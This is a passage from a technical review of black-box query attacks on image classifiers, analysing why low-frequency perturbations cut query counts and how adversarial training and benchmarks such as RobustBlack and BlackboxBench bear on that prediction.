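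The same square root applies to the random gradient-free attack that Cheng and colleagues tested, which resembles NES, uses 50 queries per estimate and takes steps of a fixed $L_2$ length. They made the noise smooth by drawing it on a 50-by-50 grid and copying each value into a block of pixels. If the square root fully explained the three advantages, the gradient share for these blocky patterns would be between 6% and 20%. For *QEBA*, which used 100 queries per estimate, an $a$ of 0.25 predicts a factor of 2. The 1.6 in the table comes from interpolating between success rates on 50 image pairs, so the difference may be due to chance.

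SimBA (Guo et al., 2019) adds or subtracts one direction at a time, without estimating a gradient. It draws the directions without repeats from an orthogonal set, so $T$ accepted steps of size $\epsilon$ produce a perturbation of length exactly $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. SimBA-DCT uses whole cosine waves as directions instead of single pixel values, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side and widening the band if those run out.

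With a fixed $\epsilon$, steeper slopes reduce both the number of steps and the size of the perturbation. If the loss is linear, the number of steps times the squared perturbation length falls by a factor of about $ad/k$. On ImageNet, the average number of queries fell from 1,665 to 1,283 and the average $L_2$ norm from 3.98 to 3.06. The product therefore fell by a factor of about 2.2, which corresponds to the advantage at equal perturbation size and is still far below 26.

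The remaining gap probably comes partly from the inflated estimate of $a$ and partly from images that need higher frequencies. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for SimBA, but it failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while SimBA always succeeded. A curved loss does not obviously explain the gap. On an example image, 98% of the waves lowered the confidence when added or subtracted, but only 73% of the pixels did, so the curvature there should have favored the waves.

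The calculation also predicts that narrower bands are better until they no longer contain a small enough perturbation. Guo and colleagues instead found that random noise of a given size fooled the network most often when the band was about an eighth of the image's side length. The lowest frequencies may contain less of the gradient than the Carlini-Wagner figures imply, or the noise may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

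### CIFAR-10 and the effect of image size

On CIFAR-10, SimBA-DCT needed slightly more queries than SimBA and produced slightly larger perturbations (an $L_2$ norm of 2.21 against 2.04). At equal perturbation size, the advantage is about 0.8. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images. Others gave the same explanation when frequency masks failed on CIFAR-10.

The formula points to a different cause. If the attacker keeps an eighth of the side length, $d/k$ is 64 whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. Image size matters only if it changes $a$. An advantage of 1 means that the subspace holds only its proportional share of the gradient. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found nearly equal margins across the spectrum on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

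Using the DCT, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) also found, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, that adversarial training shifted gradients from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gradients were already in the low and middle frequencies before adversarial training, which concentrated them further. Low-frequency noise is therefore poorly suited to attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it should work well against an adversarially trained one despite the small images.

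### What changes after adversarial training

Absolute query counts depend on the margin as well as on $a$. Let $B$ be the attacker's $L_2$ budget and $r$ the full-space margin. A step of length $B$ along the estimated gradient reaches the decision boundary if its cosine with the true gradient is at least $r/B$, so the attacker needs $c=(r/B)^2$. With $r_F=r/\sqrt a$ for the margin inside the low-frequency subspace, the required numbers of slopes are

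$$q_{\text{full}}=d\left(\frac{r}{B}\right)^2,\qquad q_{\text{low}}=k\left(\frac{r_F}{B}\right)^2$$

The table applies the margins from the earlier two-band example to a 224-pixel image, with an eighth of the side length kept and a budget of 20.

| | $a$ | Full margin | Low margin | Slopes, full | Slopes, low | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 1.2 | 2 | 542 | 24 | 23 |
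| After training | 90% | 9.5 | 10 | 33,900 | 588 | 58 |

After training, the low-frequency attack needs 25 times as many queries as before, and the full-space attack needs more than 60 times as many. The low-frequency attack's query advantage therefore grows from a factor of 23 to a factor of 58.

How much the advantage can grow depends on the initial value of $a$. If a low-frequency band one eighth of the side length wide already contains 40% of an ordinary ImageNet network's gradient, training can raise the advantage by a factor of 2.5 at most. Maiya and colleagues used 8-by-8-pixel blocks, in which that band corresponds roughly to the lowest of the 64 frequencies, so their maps do not show how close trained networks come to this limit. Attacks that use a fixed number of queries per step should gain only the square root of any such factor.

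A tight budget can cancel the advantage. With independent random patterns, the theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives an advantage of about

$$\frac{d}{k}\cdot\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

which falls to zero as $c$ approaches $a$. In the example, reducing the budget from 20 to 10.1 lowers the advantage after training from 56 to 10, and below 10 the low-frequency attack cannot succeed at all. Adversarial training raises both $a$ and $c$, so the outcome depends on the budget as well as on the gradient.

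A cleaning step can also raise $a$, because the fast patterns it removes have slopes near zero. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with at most 10,000 queries, smooth noise raised the success rate from 50% to 84% against Liao and colleagues' denoiser and from 42% to 70% against JPEG compression. It also raised the rate from 20% to 55% against random resizing, which does not specifically remove fast patterns. There, steeper slopes may have been easier to detect among the random changes in the network's outputs.

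### Why the same limit does not help a white-box attacker

A white-box attacker computes the whole gradient at once, so a frequency mask doesn't reduce the number of slopes it has to estimate. With an $L_2$ budget of $B$, a step along the exact gradient raises a linear loss by $B\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2$. The best masked step raises it by $\sqrt a$ times as much, where $a$ is the fraction of the squared gradient norm that the mask keeps. At $a = 0.9$, the mask reduces the increase by about 5%, and as $a$ approaches 1, the masked step approaches the unmasked one.

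The masks' failure in white-box attacks on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks is therefore compatible with a large advantage for query attackers on the same networks.

### Results that would contradict the prediction

An experimenter can measure the predicted advantage without the gradient by comparing slopes along random directions. The average squared slope is $a\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2^2/k$ along low-frequency directions and $\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2^2/d$ along full-space directions, so their ratio is $ad/k$. Cheng and colleagues already estimate the gradient's length during an attack from squared slopes along 10 random directions.

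The strongest test would measure this ratio on an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same design, then run the same attack in both spaces at equal $L_2$ budget and success rate. The prediction would be wrong if the ratio rose with adversarial training but the query advantage fell, with $c$ well below $a$ throughout. Neither a smaller advantage at a budget close to the margin nor a rise in the absolute number of queries would contradict it.

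A test on CIFAR-10 would take less compute. SimBA-DCT should need fewer queries than SimBA on a PGD-trained network there, and if it still had no advantage, image size would be the better explanation. Training can also lower $a$. Maiya and colleagues trained networks only on perturbations from a single frequency band and found them robust to attacks in that band. If training on low-frequency perturbations lowers $a$, the query advantage should shrink.

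## Query attacks measured on adversarially trained models

Testing whether the query advantage grows after adversarial training requires running the same attack on an adversarially trained network twice, once in the full space and once limited to low frequencies. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks, and *RobustBlack* compared fewer attacks on stronger networks. Both benchmarks include adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but they rank different attacks against one another, and neither reports the query advantage.

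Two other studies come closer. Brunner and colleagues tested smooth noise on networks that mostly had ensemble adversarial training, but compared distances instead of queries. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested networks with stronger training, running one attack with and without a restriction to directions learned from gradients, not to low frequencies. For these networks, they report distances and accuracy instead of queries.

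### Four query attacks in RobustBlack

*RobustBlack* tested 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Four of them query the target. Square uses the target's scores and sets the perturbation to plus or minus the full budget inside randomly placed squares. SignFlip uses only the target's output labels and flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation. Each was limited to 1,000 queries per image.

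The other two attacks, BASES and TREMBA, also use source networks. BASES, the ensemble search also tried on Google Cloud Vision, uses about 20 queries to adjust the weights it gives to its source networks. TREMBA trains a generator on source networks, then uses about 4,000 queries to search the generator's low-dimensional input. The table shows untargeted success rates, with the white-box AutoAttack for comparison.

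| Target | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | over 40% | 40% or less | 89.6% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, with heavy data augmentation | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
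| Swin-L, with heavy data augmentation | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Square is the strongest query attack on every adversarially trained network in the table, although it uses no source network. TREMBA and BASES lose nearly all their effectiveness because their source networks were trained only in the ordinary way. The last two networks combined adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining, which roughly halved Square's success rate.

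Neither Square nor SignFlip explicitly limits frequency, but both tend to produce coarse patterns. On a 224-pixel image, a uniform square 20 pixels wide has more than 80% of its squared length in the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side, compared with 1.6% for a single pixel. SignFlip's default settings reduce the search space by a factor of 2, apparently along each side. Square's lead is therefore consistent with an advantage for low frequencies, but the attacks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish one.

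*RobustBlack* highlights the transfer attack LGV, whose success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.17% on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. These models differ in architecture as well as training, but the architecture does not explain the drop, because the rate also fell from 90.11% to 1.33% or 2.92% (*RobustBlack* gives both figures) when both models were ResNet-50s.

### Robust networks as the source

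An attacker can regain some success against robust targets by computing perturbations on robust source networks. With these sources, the success rate on the Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6% for BASES and from 1.3% to 4.4% for TREMBA. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, it rose from 2.4% to 12.0% for BASES and from 4.1% to 10.6% for TREMBA. The average gain across all attacks and robust targets in this test was about 6.4 percentage points.

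The same change weakened the attacks against an undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35 points, with BASES falling from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore risks losing more by changing the source than they could gain.

LGV barely benefited from a robust source model because it first trains the source further at a high learning rate. *RobustBlack* found that this extra training removed the source's robustness, leaving all ten resulting networks with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

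These experiments also show how the effect of smoothing depends on the source model's training. *RobustBlack* ran a momentum attack with random resizing, both with and without Dong and colleagues' 15-pixel Gaussian kernel. The source was a WideResNet-101-2 with either ordinary or adversarial training. Each cell gives the success rate without the kernel, then with it.

| Target | Ordinary source | Robust source |
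|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 66.0% → 41.5% | 15.3% → 8.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.5% → 2.0% | 13.8% → 12.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.9% → 1.2% | 9.7% → 7.3% |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.9% → 1.2% | 8.7% → 6.8% |
| Mixture of a robust and an ordinary network | 2.8% → 2.1% | 7.1% → 5.1% |

With an ordinary source, the kernel hurt against the undefended target and helped against all three purely robust ones, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points at this budget. This fits the view that smoothing directs the perturbation toward frequencies that adversarially trained networks still respond to. At 16/255, with a different ordinary source and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the target, the kernel raised the rate from 13.1% to 18.0%.

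The smoothing kernel made attacks from a robust source model less effective against every target. Such a model's gradients are already mostly low-frequency, and the kernel apparently weakened components that help the attack. If so, smoothness helps an attacker mainly as a substitute for knowing the target's gradient, which a query attacker doesn't know at the start.

### BlackboxBench and its much higher success rates

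Zheng and colleagues tested query attacks on two adversarially trained ResNets. Their attacks were targeted, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255) and up to 100,000 queries per image. QEBA, which builds on HopSkipJump, had a success rate of about 40%. SignFlip exceeded 70%, as did RayS, another label-only attack that searches over patterns of signs.

*RobustBlack* measured a success rate of about 4% for SignFlip on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though its attacks were untargeted, which is easier. Its attacker had half the perturbation budget and a hundredth of the queries that Zheng and colleagues allowed. The networks probably differed in strength too. One of Zheng and colleagues' two networks used fast adversarial training, which takes a single gradient step, and they list its training budget as only 1/255.

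Even so, a targeted success rate above 70% is surprisingly high. AutoAttack, with full access to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, produced a wrong label of any kind on only 44% of images at 4/255. The BlackboxBench rates are therefore weak evidence about query attacks on strongly trained networks.

QEBA's lower rate is not evidence against low frequencies either. SignFlip and RayS are designed for $L_\infty$ budgets, in which changing every pixel by the full amount uses no more of the budget than changing one. QEBA follows an estimated gradient, as HopSkipJump does, so HopSkipJump is the fair baseline for it. BlackboxBench includes both attacks, but its discussion of defenses does not compare them.

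Two other attacks are also built on HopSkipJump: NonLinear-BA, which draws its noise from a trained generative model, and PSBA, which adjusts the scale of its search as it goes. Zheng and colleagues report that both reached about the same 40% success rate as QEBA. In this rough comparison, a subspace chosen for smoothness did not clearly do better or worse than a learned one, although large differences in the number of queries can occur despite similar final success rates.

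BlackboxBench supports one premise of the predicted advantage on large, current networks. Zheng and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the gradients of a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The ordinary networks were sensitive across most of the spectrum except the very lowest frequencies, while the adversarially trained ones were most sensitive at those lowest frequencies. The shift toward low frequencies found on other ImageNet networks therefore extends to these newer designs.

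### How failed attacks distort query counts

Zheng and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks used about as many queries as attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 but succeeded much less often. Their random-noise defense, which adds Gaussian noise to every query, mainly raised the number of queries. They conclude that the two defenses resist attacks in different ways.

Part of this difference may arise because their average and median query counts include only successful attacks, which leaves out images that become too hard to attack. Zheng and colleagues themselves found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries. If adversarial training makes many images too hard to attack, the remaining ones are those that were easiest to begin with, and their query count can stay low.

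The same rule can hide or reverse a query advantage. Suppose a low-frequency attack needs a quarter as many queries as the full-space attack on each of four images, and the attacker stops at 10,000 queries.

| | Full space | Low frequency | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | 1,000; 3,000; 12,000; 40,000 | 250; 750; 3,000; 10,000 | 4 on every image |
| Images fooled within the limit | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | – |
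| Average over successes | 2,000 | 3,500 | 0.57 |
| Median over successes | 2,000 | 1,875 | 1.07 |
| Queries to fool half the images | 3,000 | 750 | 4 |

The low-frequency attack appears slower on average because it also succeeds on the hard images. Only the last row shows its true advantage, because that row compares the two attacks at the same success rate and counts failed attacks as unfinished runs.

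A query attack on a robust network may never fool half the images, in which case the median number of queries is undefined. AutoAttack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images at 4/255. Unless a query attack outperforms AutoAttack, researchers have to compare query attacks at a lower success rate, such as 10%.

Speeding up successful attacks also saves few queries when the success rate is low. SignFlip's 1.7% success rate on the Swin-L amounts to at most 83 of the 5,000 images. If every failed attack uses its full 1,000 queries, failures account for more than 98% of all queries, so halving the queries used by successful attacks would reduce the total by less than 1%. A low-frequency version would help an attacker mainly if it turned some of the failures into successes.

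The perturbation budget changes these results more than the number of queries does. At budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255, TREMBA fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 3.6%, 9.5% and 32.7% of images, and BASES fooled it on 2.8%, 5.1% and 13.8%. One reason is that, under the linear calculation of query counts, a budget four times as large needs one-sixteenth as many gradient measurements. Savings measured at 16/255 therefore do not reliably predict savings at 4/255.

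*RobustBlack* may mix the two budgets in its summary, which names Square as the strongest attack and reports that adversarial training cut Square's success rate from 79.04% to 16.06%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 79% as Square's result at 16/255 with twice the queries, while the 16% matches its result on the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. Part of the drop may therefore come from the smaller budget.

*RobustBlack* also concludes that extra queries make a negligible difference. That holds for BASES, whose success rate at 16/255 rose only from 13.8% to 14.1% when the query limit doubled. TREMBA's success rate rose from 32.7% to 37.8%, which is not negligible. At 4/255, four times as many search steps raised TREMBA's rate from 3.6% to 5.2%. Both attacks depend on source networks, so these tests don't show whether Square or SignFlip would have succeeded more often with more than 1,000 queries.

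### Low rank and low frequency

Liu and colleagues restrict query attacks in a way that does not mention frequency. They start from a classifier whose scores are locally linear. Let $J_y$ and $J_k$ be the gradients of the scores for the correct label and its closest rival, and let $m$ be the correct label's lead. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap is

$$\delta^*=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=J_k-J_y$$

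This perturbation combines two of the classifier's gradients, and the classifier has one gradient per class. For a given ImageNet photograph, all such perturbations therefore lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, out of about 150,000. Liu and colleagues call this a low-rank structure.

A query attacker cannot use the argument on its own, because the gradients change from image to image and computing them requires access to the network. The attacker needs a set of directions that can be found in advance and works for many images. Only experiments can show whether such a set exists.

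Their first experiment concerns a different kind of rank, the rank of a perturbation as a matrix of pixel values. They decomposed white-box perturbations into singular values, which measure the strength of the row-and-column patterns in a matrix. Perturbations rebuilt from only the largest 20% of the singular values had a median $L_2$ norm of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, the changes to the singular values clustered even more tightly around zero than on ordinary networks.

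Low-frequency perturbations are a special case of low-rank ones. A perturbation built from the lowest $n$ by $n$ DCT coefficients is a matrix product with rank at most $n$, so keeping an eighth of the side length limits the rank to 28 out of 224. But a low-rank perturbation can have high frequency. A checkerboard has rank 1, since every row is the same alternating pattern or its negative, yet it has the highest possible frequency. Finding that perturbations have low rank is therefore consistent with frequency being the real cause, but does not establish it.

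### A learned restriction on robust networks

Liu and colleagues built their restricted search by first computing gradients for about 9,000 images on an ordinary DenseNet-121. They weighted the gradients by how much each pixel mattered to the prediction and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The attacker draws random noise in the compressed space, and the decoder turns it into an image-sized pattern for the query attack to test.

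HopSkipJump ran with and without this noise until both versions were close to convergence. Each row in the table is based on 100 images. The ranges cover four ways of computing the pixel maps.

| Target | Adversarial training | Budget | Success, full space | Success, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, bird photographs | none | $L_2$ = 2 | 34% | 80–83% |
| ResNet-50, bird photographs | TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy and robustness | $L_2$ = 2 | 26% | 74–76% |
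| ResNet-18, ImageNet | trained at 4/255 | $L_\infty$ = 4/255 | 42% | 53–54% |
| WideResNet-34-10, ImageNet | a cheaper scheme, trained at 8/255 | $L_\infty$ = 4/255 | 24% | 40–43% |

The learned noise helped on every network. The gain on ResNet-18 is only 11 or 12 images out of 100, so that result is uncertain on its own, but the gains on the other networks are larger. Liu and colleagues give no query counts for the adversarially trained networks, so the query advantage on those networks cannot be calculated. On the undefended bird classifier, full-space HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reach a 34% success rate, while the restricted version needed fewer than 1,000, a more than tenfold advantage.

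The two bird classifiers offer the closest comparison of models with and without adversarial training, since they share an architecture, a dataset and a norm. The learned noise reduced the median perturbation by a factor of slightly more than three in both cases, from 2.64 to between 0.82 and 0.86 without adversarial training, and from 2.95 to about 0.9 with it.

This does not show that adversarial training leaves the advantage unchanged. The adversarially trained classifier needed perturbations only about 10% longer than the ordinary one, so training had added very little robustness. The ImageNet networks are more robust, but Liu and colleagues round their median $L_\infty$ distances to two decimals, so a reported fall from 0.02 to 0.01 could be anything from almost no reduction to an almost fivefold one.

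As with the masked gradient attacks, a higher final success rate for the restricted attack means that the full-space attack had stopped short of the best perturbation. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the restricted attack's 53–54% is within sampling error of the 50.5% that *RobustBlack* reports for AutoAttack on what appears to be the same network. The full-space attack reached 42%, so it may still have had room to improve. Square reached only 20.6% on that network with 1,000 queries, probably in large part because of the query limit.

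### Whether the restriction has to be about frequency

Liu and colleagues' gains show that an attacker can benefit from a restriction that isn't defined by frequency. Frequency may still matter, because the learned noise may itself be smooth. The encoder halves the image's side length four times, so the decoder builds each pattern from a grid of 14 by 14 values per channel. Liu and colleagues do not report the patterns' frequencies.

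They did test another learned subspace, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the gradients vary most. With 9,024 components, it did about as well as the unrestricted attack. This subspace is about the same size as the low-frequency one in *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a recent score-based attack that draws its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side (9,408 dimensions). So a small subspace is not enough to help, even if it comes from real gradients. However, if each of the 9,000 images supplied one gradient, 9,024 components would keep every direction in the data, including the noise, so this was not a demanding test of linear subspaces.

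TREMBA also restricts its perturbations to a low-dimensional space, using a generator trained on ordinary networks, but it succeeded on only 3.6% of images against the robust ResNet-50. The generator learns specific patterns that fool its source networks, whereas Liu and colleagues' decoder supplies directions for an attack that then estimates the target's own gradient. Their attack therefore depends less on the source and target sharing weaknesses.

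Restricting an attack's search to low frequencies requires no source network or training images. Some attacks now use frequency information without restricting the search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the clean image's frequency statistics only to choose the starting direction, which takes no queries. The search can then still reach perturbations that a fixed subspace would exclude.

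Liu and colleagues compared the learned noise only with unrestricted noise and with other learned restrictions, so we don't know how much of its gain comes from smoothness. To find out, it needs to be compared with low-frequency noise of the same dimension, in the same attack and on the same robust network.
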